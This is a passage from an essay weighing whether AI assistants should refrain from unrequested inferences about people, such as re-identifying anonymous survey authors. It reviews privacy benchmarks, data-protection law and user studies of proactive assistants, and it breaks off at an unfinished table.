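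The samples were small, and the researchers in the first group had unusually large public footprints, so Chen and colleagues treat the exposure they found as a likely upper bound. The profiles also contained errors, about seven in a profile of 96 facts at 93% accuracy. But every model in these tests is at least a year old, so current agents can probably do more.

The researchers told all of these systems to identify or profile people. An opponent of the norm can fairly reply that the experiments show what a curious or malicious user could do with an agent, which is a reason for rules about requests. They provide no direct evidence about an assistant that nobody has asked to identify anyone.

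The reply is that when re-identifying people was hard, only those with both the ability and the intent did it. In 2006 it took days of reporting or a purpose-built algorithm, so nobody re-identified a stranger by accident. Now that it takes almost no effort, an assistant can do it while comparing two files for some other reason, as agents sometimes did in Ko and colleagues' InferLink benchmark. A standing norm cannot restore the old protection against people who set out to identify someone, but it could restore the protection against people who had no such plan, like the HR analyst who only wanted to know why staff leave.

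### The person concerned is usually absent

Privacy rules often rely on people to protect their own interests by reading a notice, giving or refusing consent, or objecting. People who do not know they are being discussed can do none of this. Writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the attorney Jennifer Dickey gives the example of a smart home assistant that notices a user's spouse coming home late every night and starts recommending supplements for insomnia. The spouse may never have used the device or agreed to anything. Dickey points out that people can use rights such as access, correction and objection only once an organization recognizes that it holds data about them, and that organizations generally have no duty to guess whom their systems' inferences might affect.

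Objecting earlier, when someone first publishes the facts, is not much easier. Chen and colleagues reproduce a post from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu by a student whose university had featured them in promotional articles, with their photo and field of study. The student had resisted but, after a pep talk from a teacher, appeared in the articles anyway. Years of such articles are now searchable by name and region. The post attracted more than 13,000 likes, and the most prominent feeling in its 2,159 comments was helplessness. In the researchers' test with 30 volunteers, three-quarters found that others had published information about them without their consent, and all of them said they had no control over the sources.

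Absent people also can't correct mistakes. Thelma Arnold often looked up her friends' medical problems, and a system profiling her from those searches could easily have concluded that she had the illnesses herself. She would have noticed the error if she had seen the profile. The searches also contained information about her friends, who hadn't searched for anything.

The best objection to this argument is that it would rule out too much, since a person's absence alone does not show that they would mind being discussed. People constantly discuss others who are not there, and they need to. An assistant that refused to discuss anyone absent could not help people write a reference, handle a complaint about a landlord or plan a surprise party.

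An absent person's lack of consent matters when an inference has nothing else in its favor. When a user asks for help with a complaint about a landlord, the user's interest weighs against the landlord's, and the assistant can help without asking the landlord first. When the user has not asked for an inference and the task does not need it, the user has shown no interest that could outweigh the absent person's. The warehouse supervisor would almost certainly object to the analyst learning what he wrote, and the company had in effect promised to respect that objection when it called the survey anonymous. The argument is weaker where the absent person might welcome the inference, for example because it reveals that they are in danger.

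### An unwanted inference offers little and may last

A simple calculation shows why it matters that nobody asked. Let p be the probability that an inference about someone is right, b the benefit to the user if it is right, h the harm to the person if it is right, and m the harm if it is wrong, which may fall on whoever the assistant has mistakenly named. The expected value of stating it is

V = p·b − p·h − (1 − p)·m.

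If the user has asked for the inference, b may be large enough to justify the risk. If the user has not asked and the task does not need it, b is usually close to zero, so V is negative whenever h and m are positive. A more accurate assistant does not solve the problem, because raising p only replaces some of the harm of wrongly naming a colleague with the harm of correctly naming the supervisor.

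Users may not want such inferences about themselves either. Chen and colleagues quote an X user who was researching another place for work. Grok, the platform's assistant, repeatedly mentioned the town it had inferred the user lived in "for comparison". The user thought Grok had worked this out from their internet address and advised others to hide theirs. This is a single complaint about an inference from one fact, but it shows that an unrequested remark can make some users trust an assistant less.

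The harm also grows with time if the assistant or its operator keeps the inference. Narayanan and Shmatikov describe a Netflix subscriber, Alice, whose film history someone has linked to her name. If she ever opens an anonymous account as "Ecila", anything revealing she says there about the films she rated could lead back to her. She has lost what they call forward privacy, meaning that one breach should not make the next one easier. Ohm, quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, similarly writes that re-identification "gains power through accretion", meaning that each link between two datasets helps to make the next.

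Ko and colleagues' agent put names to people in AOL's logs about twenty years after AOL released them, which shows how long people can remain identifiable from such records. Conversations with AI assistants leave similar records. The same researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths in a set of ChatGPT logs and gave an agent 30 conversations with revealing content. It correctly named one person, from a group of no more than 12 potential users. That result was modest, and the agent had to combine clues about the person's research, role, location and career. If an assistant has already written its guess about someone's identity into a conversation, anyone who later reads the log gets the name without having to combine those clues.

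However, an inference can be useful even when nobody asked for it. Suppose a pharmacist asks an assistant to tidy up two patient lists that use different ID numbers. The assistant notices from birth dates, addresses and prescriptions that two entries refer to the same woman, who is taking a dangerous combination of drugs. The pharmacist did not ask for a match but would be horrified if the assistant had kept it to itself. Good human colleagues are valuable partly because they mention things nobody thought to ask about.

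Here b is large, so the calculation favors speaking, and a default can allow exceptions for serious danger. For less urgent cases, the reply is that leaving out an inference is easier to undo than stating it. A user who wants the inference can ask for it, but if the assistant states it and the person concerned would have objected, nobody can make the user forget it. This reply holds only if the user knows there is something to ask about, and sometimes the user won't. The argument therefore supports a default with exceptions, and it is strongest for inferences like the one about the supervisor, where the user's task would have gone just as well without it.

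### What data-protection law says about inferences

Two principles in European data-protection law resemble the argument that an unneeded inference is not worth its risk. Purpose limitation means an organization must specify why it is collecting personal data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. Data minimization means it should process only the data that the purpose requires. In the survey case, the company keeps its staff list to manage employment and ran the survey to learn what its staff think as a group. Identifying who wrote one answer does not obviously serve either purpose, and the analyst's study of turnover does not require it.

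These principles cover inferences only if inferences count as personal data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) explains that they do under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if they concern an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data because they assess the candidate. By the same reasoning, the assistant's remark is the supervisor's personal data even if he did not write the answer. The organization responsible must then meet the GDPR's duties on accuracy, erasure and storage limitation (keeping personal data no longer than its purpose requires). But the law was not written for probabilistic conclusions, and neither the GDPR nor India's data-protection act explains how someone could show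 that one is inaccurate. An assistant's memory also raises the question of how long to keep the data, because it has no end date unless someone sets one.

Dickey's article adds that regulators treat a prediction about someone's health as health data, which has stronger protection, even when a system made the prediction from shopping habits. She also describes two American state laws that address inferences directly. California's privacy act defines personal information to include inferences a business draws to profile a consumer. The state's authorities have said that businesses must disclose these inferences to the consumer even if they come from public information, which is another reason to doubt that an inference is acceptable just because the information behind it was public. Colorado has a category of sensitive data inferences, such as deducing someone's religion from location data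 that shows a visit to a mosque. A company must delete these within hours unless the person explicitly consents, and Dickey notes that it can't seek consent from someone it has no way to contact.

The state rules she describes mostly govern what happens to an inference after it is made. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that making one can itself be unlawful. In their book, published as a preprint in October 2026, they imagine an AI agent that manages loans for an Indian finance company. While choosing the tone of a payment reminder, the agent infers from the borrower's name and address that she is probably a woman in a small town. The company never asked for this inference and never told her it might happen. They argue that inferring something about a person counts as processing personal data, which India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act allows only for a purpose the person has consented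 to or the act itself permits. Servicing a loan does not obviously include working out a borrower's sex, so they conclude that an unsolicited inference of a protected attribute is unlawful, whether or not it leads to discrimination.

This argument is untested, as the authors acknowledge, and the act's operative provisions do not take effect until 2027. They also acknowledge elsewhere in the book that the act does not say whether inferring a new attribute from lawfully held data falls within the original purpose. A company could argue that writing to borrowers in a suitable tone is part of servicing their loans. A regulator would then have to decide how broadly to read the purpose, and a broad enough reading would permit almost any inference.

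The argument also concerns protected attributes such as sex, and who wrote a survey answer is not one of them. But its reasoning about purpose does not depend on the attribute being protected. If inferring a borrower's sex falls outside the purpose of servicing her loan, identifying who wrote an anonymous answer falls at least as clearly outside the purpose of studying staff turnover.

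## The case for controlling disclosure and leaving inference free

According to the argument about the Indian borrower, an assistant does wrong when it draws the conclusion. On a rival view, it may draw any conclusion about anyone, as long as it discloses nothing that the norms of the setting forbid it to share. In the survey case, it may work out that the warehouse supervisor wrote the bitter answer, and does wrong only if it tells the analyst.

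Contextual integrity supports this position because it is concerned with flows of information, and a conclusion that is never shared does not flow to anyone. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu explain that the theory does not prohibit sharing any kind of fact outright, so a patient can tell emergency services about an illness without any loss of privacy.

### One illness, four recipients

Suppose an assistant finds receipts for insulin and glucose sensors in a user's mailbox and concludes that the user has type 1 diabetes. The user then asks it to arrange a work trip. Whatever the assistant does next, it is the sender, acting for the user, and the user is the subject. The table varies the theory's other three parameters.

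| Recipient | Type of information | Transmission principle | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | A reminder to pack spare insulin | Help with the user's own trip | Yes |
| The hotel | A request for a room with a fridge | What the hotel needs to prepare the room | Yes |
| The employer's travel coordinator | The diagnosis | What the coordinator needs to approve a booking | No |
| Paramedics, if the user collapses | The diagnosis | Confidentiality, for emergency treatment | Yes |

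The user's career could suffer if the coordinator learned of the diagnosis, but telling the paramedics could save the user's life. A rule against inferring the illness would deprive the user of the reminder and the fridge. If the assistant reliably kept the diagnosis from the coordinator, the rule would bring the user no benefit.

An assistant may even need to make inferences to keep a secret. A request for a fridge and a low-sugar breakfast might reveal the diabetes to the coordinator without mentioning it. To notice this, the assistant has to work out what the coordinator would conclude from the two requests together, which is itself an aggregation inference.

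### Facts that slip out of memory

The position protects people only if assistants can keep what they know out of messages where it doesn't belong. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people. For each person, a model had about 147 facts in memory, on subjects such as debts, illnesses and divorces, and wrote messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. On average, a task required about seven of the facts, and about 84 were inappropriate to share. The researchers left the rest unscored because it was unclear whether they should be shared. A separate model judged the messages, counting a fact as revealed only if the message stated it in full.

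The table gives results for four of the eight models. Each model attempted each task five times, and a fact counts as leaked if the model revealed it at least once where it should not have.

| Model | Facts leaked | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These figures are totals over many messages, so we can't infer much from them about any single message. If a fact has a 5% chance of appearing in each reply, there is about a 23% chance that it will appear at least once in five replies, and GPT-5's 25.1% covers roughly 230 messages per person. With one attempt at each task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. But someone who uses an assistant for years may send far more than 230 messages.

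Some leaks were bizarre, such as the mention of a withheld $3,500 bonus in a message to an emergency room. Others were closer to the subject. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial facts but also leaked 14% of the unnecessary ones. Stricter privacy instructions reduced its leaks but also made it leave out more of the necessary facts. Reasoning before answering worked better, at least for one Qwen-3 model, which leaked less and still included almost as many of the necessary facts.

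*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) explains that many of the dataset's memories make sense only alongside others, and that much of the released version lacks labels. The dataset also states every fact outright in the model's memory, so it tests whether a model can withhold facts it was given. That should be easier than withholding conclusions it has reached while working on the task.

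Other work suggests that usefulness and discretion often conflict. In *CI-Work*, a test of workplace agents, violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9% and were often higher for more useful agents. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that a model fine-tuned for helpfulness may start volunteering remembered details where they don't belong, such as mentioning a family inheritance dispute in a visa application.

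What other agents post also affects disclosure. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) gave 2,533 agents the private details of invented people and let them post on a simulated social network for 25 simulated days. Of about 111,000 posts and replies, roughly 2,500, or 2.3%, revealed something private. The rate was 12.8% for replies that followed a leaking reply and 1.6% for replies that followed one without a leak. The researchers compare this to peer pressure, but some of the difference probably comes from the topic. Leak rates were under 2% in technical forums and over 16% in the introductions forum, so leaking replies would cluster there even if no agent influenced another.

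In a separate experiment, Priyanshu and colleagues placed one agent at a time in a frozen copy of the network and told some of them not to reveal private information. The instruction cut the number of leaking posts from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o. A small language model judged which posts leaked, and the researchers treat their leak rates as an upper bound.

### Where the norms come from

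It is also unclear what the agents should have done on the introductions forum. Even if most members name their employer, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu would object to calling that the norm, because they think a norm is more than common behavior or preference. They argue that machine-learning researchers have borrowed the vocabulary of contextual integrity without its substance, which they called "CI-washing" in a January 2025 draft. They dropped that phrase from the version published later that year, where they say that researchers apply the theory inadequately.

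A review of nine works on language models found that seven described information flows with all five parameters, but only one defined privacy by whether a flow is appropriate. The others measured leaks of sensitive data, compliance with a law, or whether a model shared more than a task required. None identified the norms of a real social setting. Most used statutes or people's stated preferences instead, and both are poor substitutes. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. Patients may dislike a rule that doctors must report certain diseases, even though it serves public health.

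The nine works also skipped the theory's last step, which is to ask whether a norm should be kept, since a new technology may be justified in breaking it. The answer depends on who gains and loses from the new flow of information, whether the flow is fair, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting.

*CIMemories* appeared after the critique but is open to the same objection. Its labels came from GPT-5, which played three characters with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. The labels are therefore a model's predictions of what people would prefer. Requiring agreement makes the labels credible for obvious violations, such as telling an emergency room about someone's bonus, which people can recognize as inappropriate without a theory. The objection has more force in borderline cases, which the benchmark mostly leaves out.

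The critique is also a problem for the disclosure-only position. An assistant that follows "the norms of the setting" must know what they are, and people have had little time to settle norms for assistants that read their mail. Under the standing norm, the assistant has a narrower question to answer, which is whether the user or the task calls for the inference. That is often hard too, but the assistant can usually look for the answer in the request. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2026), in *Privacy Bias in Language Models*, have since proposed their own measure, which compares the appropriateness a model assigns to an information flow with an expected value that somebody still has to supply.

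### Replies that reveal what they never state

Even if the norms are clear and an assistant never states a forbidden fact, its replies can still reveal it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 950 test cases. In each case, an assistant's memory held 27 ordinary statements about an invented person and three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or financial distress. The assistant answered a routine message about a hotel, flight or meal. A second model read only the reply and offered up to three guesses about that person's private attributes.

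The researchers scored only tasks that the assistant could complete without meeting any need stated in the sensitive records. They subtracted the rate at which the second model made the same guess when those records were missing. They counted an attribute as revealed if any of five replies gave it away. The table shows the results when the assistant was instructed not to overshare.

| Model | Reply met the task's needs | Reply named the attribute | Reader's first guess was right | One of three guesses was right |
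|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% | 0.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.2% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96.2% | 2.9% | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 94.8% | 14.7% | 33.4% | 37.4% |

Three of these models almost never named the attribute when given a simple privacy instruction, but the instruction did much less to prevent hints, such as requests for meals with less salt, a seat near a restroom, or a slower ride to save money. More reasoning did not solve the problem either. Without the instruction, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high reduced how often it named the attribute from 18.1% of cases to 4.9%, but how often the reader's first guess was right fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%.

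The second model was instructed to act as an adversary looking for private attributes, so it searched harder than most recipients would. A hotel clerk with forty bookings to process won't read an email that way. Counting the worst of five replies also overstates the risk from a single email. But a colleague who already knows the user might need fewer hints than a stranger.

The main difficulty for the disclosure-only position is that a reply can reveal an unstated inference that shaped it, so controlling disclosure may require limits on what the assistant infers or uses. The experiment supports limits on use more than limits on inference. When Huang and colleagues removed the names of the conditions from GPT-6.1 Sol's memory, leaving details such as a list of glucose monitors and insulin, the reader's first guess was right in 20.6% of cases, almost the same as before. The assistant may have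 inferred diabetes from the supplies, or it may have passed on details about them without drawing any conclusion, in which case a rule against inference would not have helped.

### Harmless answers from several agents

Disclosure is even harder to control when no single message reveals the secret. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives the example of a company where one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has the purchases made under each number, and a third has insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, even though each agent's answer looks harmless on its own.

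Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios of this kind, with both sensitive and harmless conclusions to reach. They gave the questioner a correct plan of what to ask, so their results approximate the worst case. When Qwen3-32B agents simply reasoned step by step about each question, they stopped the questioner from reaching 31.1% of the sensitive conclusions and let through 68.9% of the harmless ones. Two defenses raised the first figure considerably:

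- Each agent estimated what the questioner already knew and might be trying to find out. The agents then blocked 88.8% of the sensitive conclusions, but harmless successes fell to 57.1%.
- All the agents shared their question histories and voted, and one vote to block was enough. They blocked 86.5% of the sensitive conclusions and allowed 70.2% of the harmless ones.

When GPT-5 agents estimated what the questioner knew, their blocking rate rose from 70.5% to 94.2%, while their success rate on harmless requests fell only from 63.6% to 61.6%. Discretion may therefore interfere less with harmless requests as models improve. However, the researchers told the agents in advance which combinations of facts were sensitive, and a real company would rarely have a complete list.

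These questioners set out to learn the secrets, so the study provides no evidence about unrequested inferences. But it supports part of the disclosure-only position, because the agents protected John by working out what someone else could conclude about him. If they had avoided all aggregation inferences, they would have had no reason to refuse any of the questions.

### The defenders' answer

In response to their results, Huang and colleagues propose measures that a defender of the disclosure-only position can adopt. The assistant can ask whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medication. If a message might still reveal something, the assistant can explain the risk and ask the user to approve it. A separate model can rewrite drafts to remove revealing details the task doesn't require. The system can also withhold irrelevant memories from the model that writes the message.

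A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the wording matters. Suppose one hotel guest in 200 has type 1 diabetes. Of these guests, 60% ask for a fridge, compared with 5% of other guests, and 50% ask for a low-sugar breakfast, compared with 2% of others. Each request multiplies the odds of diabetes by the ratio of the two percentages, which is 12 for the fridge and 25 for the breakfast. The fridge alone raises the probability to about 6%. If the requests are independent within each group, the two together give odds of

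(1/199) × 12 × 25 ≈ 1.5,

which is a probability of about 60%. The assistant can therefore protect the user by asking the hotel for the fridge and letting the user order breakfast on arrival.

Some disabled people already handle disclosure this way. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026). Asked whether they had disclosed a disability, six first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis. One blind participant tells assistants to leave out stray punctuation, which a screen reader would read aloud. A wheelchair user asks for accessible outings but has never named the condition behind the request.

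Asking the user for approval works well when the information is about the user. When it is about someone else, such as the possibly pregnant colleague in the mailbox example, the user's approval gives the colleague no say. The assistant may even have to tell the user what it has inferred in order to ask.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, compared filtering an assistant's answers with making it harder for the assistant to link facts. They wrote 288 invented histories, each of which revealed a secret only when taken as a whole. In one illustration, a user mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another, and later comes across a directory showing that the code means counseling at a particular clinic. The user then asks for a packing list. When a model was given the complete histories and told not to volunteer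 private facts, it stated the full secret in at least two of three attempts in 22.9% of cases.

The researchers then tried several protections on assistants with memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of earlier conversations. To make linking harder, they replaced names and codes that appeared in several records with labels that differed each time. To control disclosure, they had a second model delete forbidden passages from the finished answer or block the whole answer. The table gives the results for two of the memory systems.

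| Protection | A-Mem: secrets stated | A-Mem: tasks completed | MemGPT: secrets stated | MemGPT: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra protection | 13.9% | 20.1% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% | 5.9% | 20.9% |
| Linking cues removed | 5.6% | 19.2% | 1.4% | 20.6% |
| Answers filtered | 0.0% | 27.8% | 0.3% | 28.1% |

Filtering did best on both measures, which supports the disclosure-only position. Part of its gain in completed tasks came from the scoring, which counted some tasks as complete only if the answer left out private details. The filter also received information about what each task permitted, which an ordinary assistant would have to work out. The scoring counted an answer as a leak only if it stated the whole secret, so it would miss a revealing hint of the kind Huang and colleagues measured. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language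 Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) go further, concluding that even harmless-looking outputs carry some information about a withheld secret and that filtering may therefore not be enough.

In cases where the model could still see every sensitive detail (the service, place and date), removing the linking cues cut the rate for MemGPT from 15.0% to 1.9%. But the same links are often useful, and Yang and colleagues found that removing the cues led to more refusals and less helpful answers.

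Training may improve the assistant's own judgment. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) used about 700 invented examples to train models to reason about what a task allows them to disclose. Yang and colleagues tested a publicly released model with this kind of training. Compared with the model it was based on, it stated fewer secrets, though still some, and completed fewer ordinary tasks.

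Of these proposals, withholding irrelevant memories is the largest concession to the other side, because it limits what a model can use before it writes anything. Defenders can still distinguish between reaching a conclusion and using it. One part of a system could infer the diabetes from the receipts and remind the user to pack insulin, while the part that writes to the travel coordinator has no access to them. The system as a whole could then still infer freely, but the rule would restrict more than disclosure.

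### Conclusions that stay inside the system

An inference that an assistant never states may still reach the company that runs the assistant. The people Taheri and colleagues interviewed had different recipients in mind. Six found it easier to tell an assistant about a disability than to tell people, mostly because they thought of the assistant as a listener that would not judge them. Three thought of the company storing the conversation, and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. If the company counts as a recipient, storing an inference in its systems is also a flow, and contextual integrity applies to it. The disclosure-only position therefore needs a rule about storage, even for inferences the assistant never states.

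Memory can also bring up information in the wrong setting when only the user sees it. Seven participants liked assistants to remember their disabilities because it saved them from explaining again. But one had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things in the morning. After that, every evening reminder to drink water came with advice to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. Another participant, who did research for clients, found that the assistant had recorded the clients' organizations as the participant's employers. In the caregiver case, the sender, recipient, subject and type of information were all acceptable, but the transmission principle had changed because the assistant applied something said for one purpose to everything that came later.

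The participants' preferences give some support to controlling information when an assistant uses it. Eight of them discussed a button on each message that would tell the assistant whether to remember it, and four did not want one. One explained that nobody can say in advance when a fact will be relevant. Taheri and colleagues also recommend that an assistant show users any disability it infers, so that they can confirm, correct or delete the inference. Under the standing norm, the assistant would make the inference only if the task needed it. Their recommendation is based on only two participants who had noticed such inferences, and it would not help a third party who never sees the screen.

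The disclosure-only position is hardest to defend when an assistant acts on an inference and tells nobody. Suppose it works out that the warehouse supervisor wrote the bitter survey answer, says nothing, and later leaves him off a list of candidates for promotion. The analyst hasn't learned what the supervisor wrote, but the supervisor has lost an opportunity because of an anonymous answer. Defenders can extend the rule to cover such uses, and most probably would. But somebody must then make sure that the inference doesn't influence any later work, which is easiest if the assistant never made the inference.

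## The case against a special rule

Under the disclosure-only position, assistants should still take special care with aggregation inferences. Skeptics doubt that these inferences need their own rule beyond the general privacy instructions developers already give their models. They argue that unrequested inference is much of what makes an assistant useful, that most people don't mind it, and that a norm inside the model won't stop anyone who sets out to identify a stranger.

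### Noticing what nobody asked about

Users would probably be grateful for some inferences that an assistant makes by combining facts about people, even if they didn't request them. Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that she takes carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, and in May that she is on the contraceptive pill. She doesn't know that carbamazepine can make the pill fail, so she doesn't ask about it. Another user, booking a hotel, forgets to say that he needs step-free access, but he once complained that a broken elevator had kept him at home and on another day asked about office ramps. A third wants clearer wording in a supply contract, and the papers show that the supplier's director has the same home address as the colleague who chose the supplier.

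Assistants often miss such things. In one test from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025), all six leading models failed to manage the interaction between carbamazepine and contraception. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) reports a similar weakness in eight models that answer questions about images. The models gave safer answers when the prompt described the user's background, but none reliably worked out a hidden vulnerability from the cues alone. A skeptic could reasonably worry that assistants already make too few useful inferences and that the standing norm would lead them to make even fewer.

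Real conversations suggest that an assistant can give risky health advice when it doesn't connect what a user has told it before. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. A second model rated the safety of the health answers from 1 to 7, first from the current conversation alone and then with a profile of lasting health facts from the user's earlier ones. Across the 5,657 conversations compared, about one in four of those first rated low-risk were rated high-risk once the model had the profile. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, with the high-risk share rising by 26 to 30 percentage points. Fasting or heavy lifting may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery.

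A model produced these risk ratings, and nobody checked what happened to the users. The instructions also let the rater deduct a point for users with several vulnerabilities, which accounts for part of the drop. It can't account for all of it, because between 12% and 15% of the conversations lost three points or more. The profile also held what ChatGPT could in principle have known, which may be more than the information it had when it answered. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), which supplied the rating scale, found that even adding users' circumstances to their prompts did not close the gap, though it made the answers safer for vulnerable people.

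*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 models notice needs that a user implies without stating. When the model had to combine two or more details into a new conclusion, GPT-5.5 passed 75.4% of the tests and the weakest model passed 6.5%. Raters also liked some kinds of initiative. In 80% of 144 comparisons, they preferred a reply that added something useful after the user had finished a task over the same model's ordinary reply. But the added remarks built on a specific earlier detail, such as advice on packing for someone about to load a car. The raters were also reading conversations with invented users, so none of the inferences were about the raters themselves.

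### General user models

Designers of proactive assistants want to make this kind of noticing routine. *Proactive Computing* (2026) defines the field's aim as building systems that infer a user's context, anticipate needs or risks, and act without an explicit request. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to build them. A general user model turns records of what someone does on a computer, such as screenshots and emails, into plain-language statements about the person, each with a confidence score. In the paper's example, the model infers from a wedding invitation on the screen that the user has been invited (confidence 1.0) and that they need to buy or rent a suit (confidence 0.4).

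The system is designed to draw inferences by combining observations. When new observations arrive, it writes new statements, retrieves older ones on the same subject and revises them together. For example, one record shows a user looking at ice cream recipes while writing, and another shows the user sending recipes to a colleague during a meeting, each with a confidence of 0.6. The system combines them into the statement that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, with a confidence of 1.0. Statements also lose relevance at different rates, so "is debugging a memory leak" fades sooner than "is a PhD student".

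The attraction is that users no longer have to explain everything. Someone who types "help me with this section" can get help with the right section because the system already has a record of the draft. Shaikh and colleagues also built an assistant called Gumbo, which uses the model to offer help without being asked. It found somewhere to rent a suit within the user's budget. It also drew up a moving plan for a participant in a five-day trial, based on the budget, the move-in date and conversations with a roommate, half of which were not in English.

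Eighteen people tested the underlying model on 200 of their own emails each. They judged about 76% of its statements correct, including all of those with the highest confidence. The confidence scores were less informative than this suggests. The researchers assessed them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct statement, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The system scored 0.17, but a constant 76% for every statement would have scored 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18. In the Gumbo trial, with five people, it scored 0.28, while a constant 79% would have scored about 0.17. Most of the error came from too little confidence, so many statements the system marked as doubtful were true. The researchers note that uncomfortably accurate statements often had low confidence scores.

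Gumbo decides whether to make a suggestion by comparing the expected value of interrupting with that of staying silent. It interrupts if

P·B − (1 − P)·C₁ > −P·C₂,

where P is the probability that the user will find the suggestion useful, B is the benefit if so, C₁ is the cost of a useless interruption, and C₂ is the cost of withholding a useful suggestion. This is the same as requiring P to exceed C₁/(B + C₁ + C₂). If B is 6 and both costs are 2, a 20% chance of being useful is enough. So many suggestions passed this test that the researchers added a limit of one per minute. Every term in the formula is a benefit or cost to the user. It has no term for harm to a roommate or friend who appears in the data, which is the harm that most concerns supporters of the standing norm.

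### What the norm would still allow

Those supporters can accept most of the skeptics' examples, because the norm covers only inferences that the task doesn't need. An assistant can't give safe advice on fasting without taking the ulcer into account, or book a suitable hotel without considering whether the traveler can enter it. Supporters could allow the warning about the contraceptive pill under an exception for serious danger.

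The contract is a harder case because the company has good reason to want to know, even though the user asked only about wording and the colleague would surely prefer silence. The shared address might also have an innocent explanation, and then the assistant would be casting suspicion on someone who did nothing wrong. It could offer to check for conflicts of interest and let the user decide. But if it makes that offer only after noticing something, the offer reveals that it noticed something, so it would have to make the same offer for every such contract. Following the norm here therefore means either asking extra questions or missing conflicts.

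Skeptics can also object that an assistant often can't tell whether two facts matter to a task until it has combined them. *Claw-Anything* (2026) includes tasks in which the calendar and official sources show nothing wrong and the assistant must search less obvious sources to find a conflict. General user models draw inferences about the user before there is any task. The assistant in *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) uses idle time to predict what a user will need, then delivers the result, queues it or stores it silently. A norm against all unrequested inference would rule out such systems and probably make ordinary assistants worse. A narrower norm, against stating or storing unneeded conclusions about other people, would preserve most of the benefit, because the health, travel and moving examples mainly concern the user.

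More initiative does not always mean better help. For *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 annotators to judge 8,000 responses by ten models in invented situations where nobody had requested help. The annotators rejected 3,575, and in 61.2% of those the help came too early or went too far. The two most successful models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, held back about three times in ten, and annotators accepted 72.9% and 69.8% of their responses. Qwen3.8-27B almost never held back and never missed a chance to help, but annotators accepted only 55.1% of its responses. Holding back is not enough on its own, since a smaller Qwen model held back in a fifth of cases and did even worse.

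The study undermines the assumption that restraint always makes an assistant less useful, though it did not measure privacy. *π-Bench* (2026), a test for proactive assistants, warns that an agent that infers too much may exceed what the user intended or misuse private context. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that personal context can also lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate.

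### Whether people mind

Monteiro and colleagues, mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States how they felt about inferences drawn from their own conversations. They adapted the general user model to work on chat histories. Their tool listed things that a model could infer about each person, with links to the messages behind them. Participants chose one inference that stood out in each of six categories, such as interests and relationships, and the tool added the most sensitive remaining inference from each. Each participant had 12 inferences to rate, except one who had 11, for a total of 215.

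Participants reacted mostly favorably. Their average comfort rating was 4 out of 5. When asked about their feelings afterwards, they rated "interested" 4.3 on average, and "upset" and "afraid" about 1.7 each. One said the tool was "almost like a journal". Participants considered 77% of the inferences accurate.

Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some inferences were wrong, as when the tool treated a detail in a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant. Others were accurate but out of place. A participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that also surprised them. The 23 inferences of this kind had an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. One woman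 said "Oh, my God, it knows" when the tool inferred that she might be socially isolated.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference, as these average ratings out of 5 show.

| Who would use the inference, and why | All inferences | Interests | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
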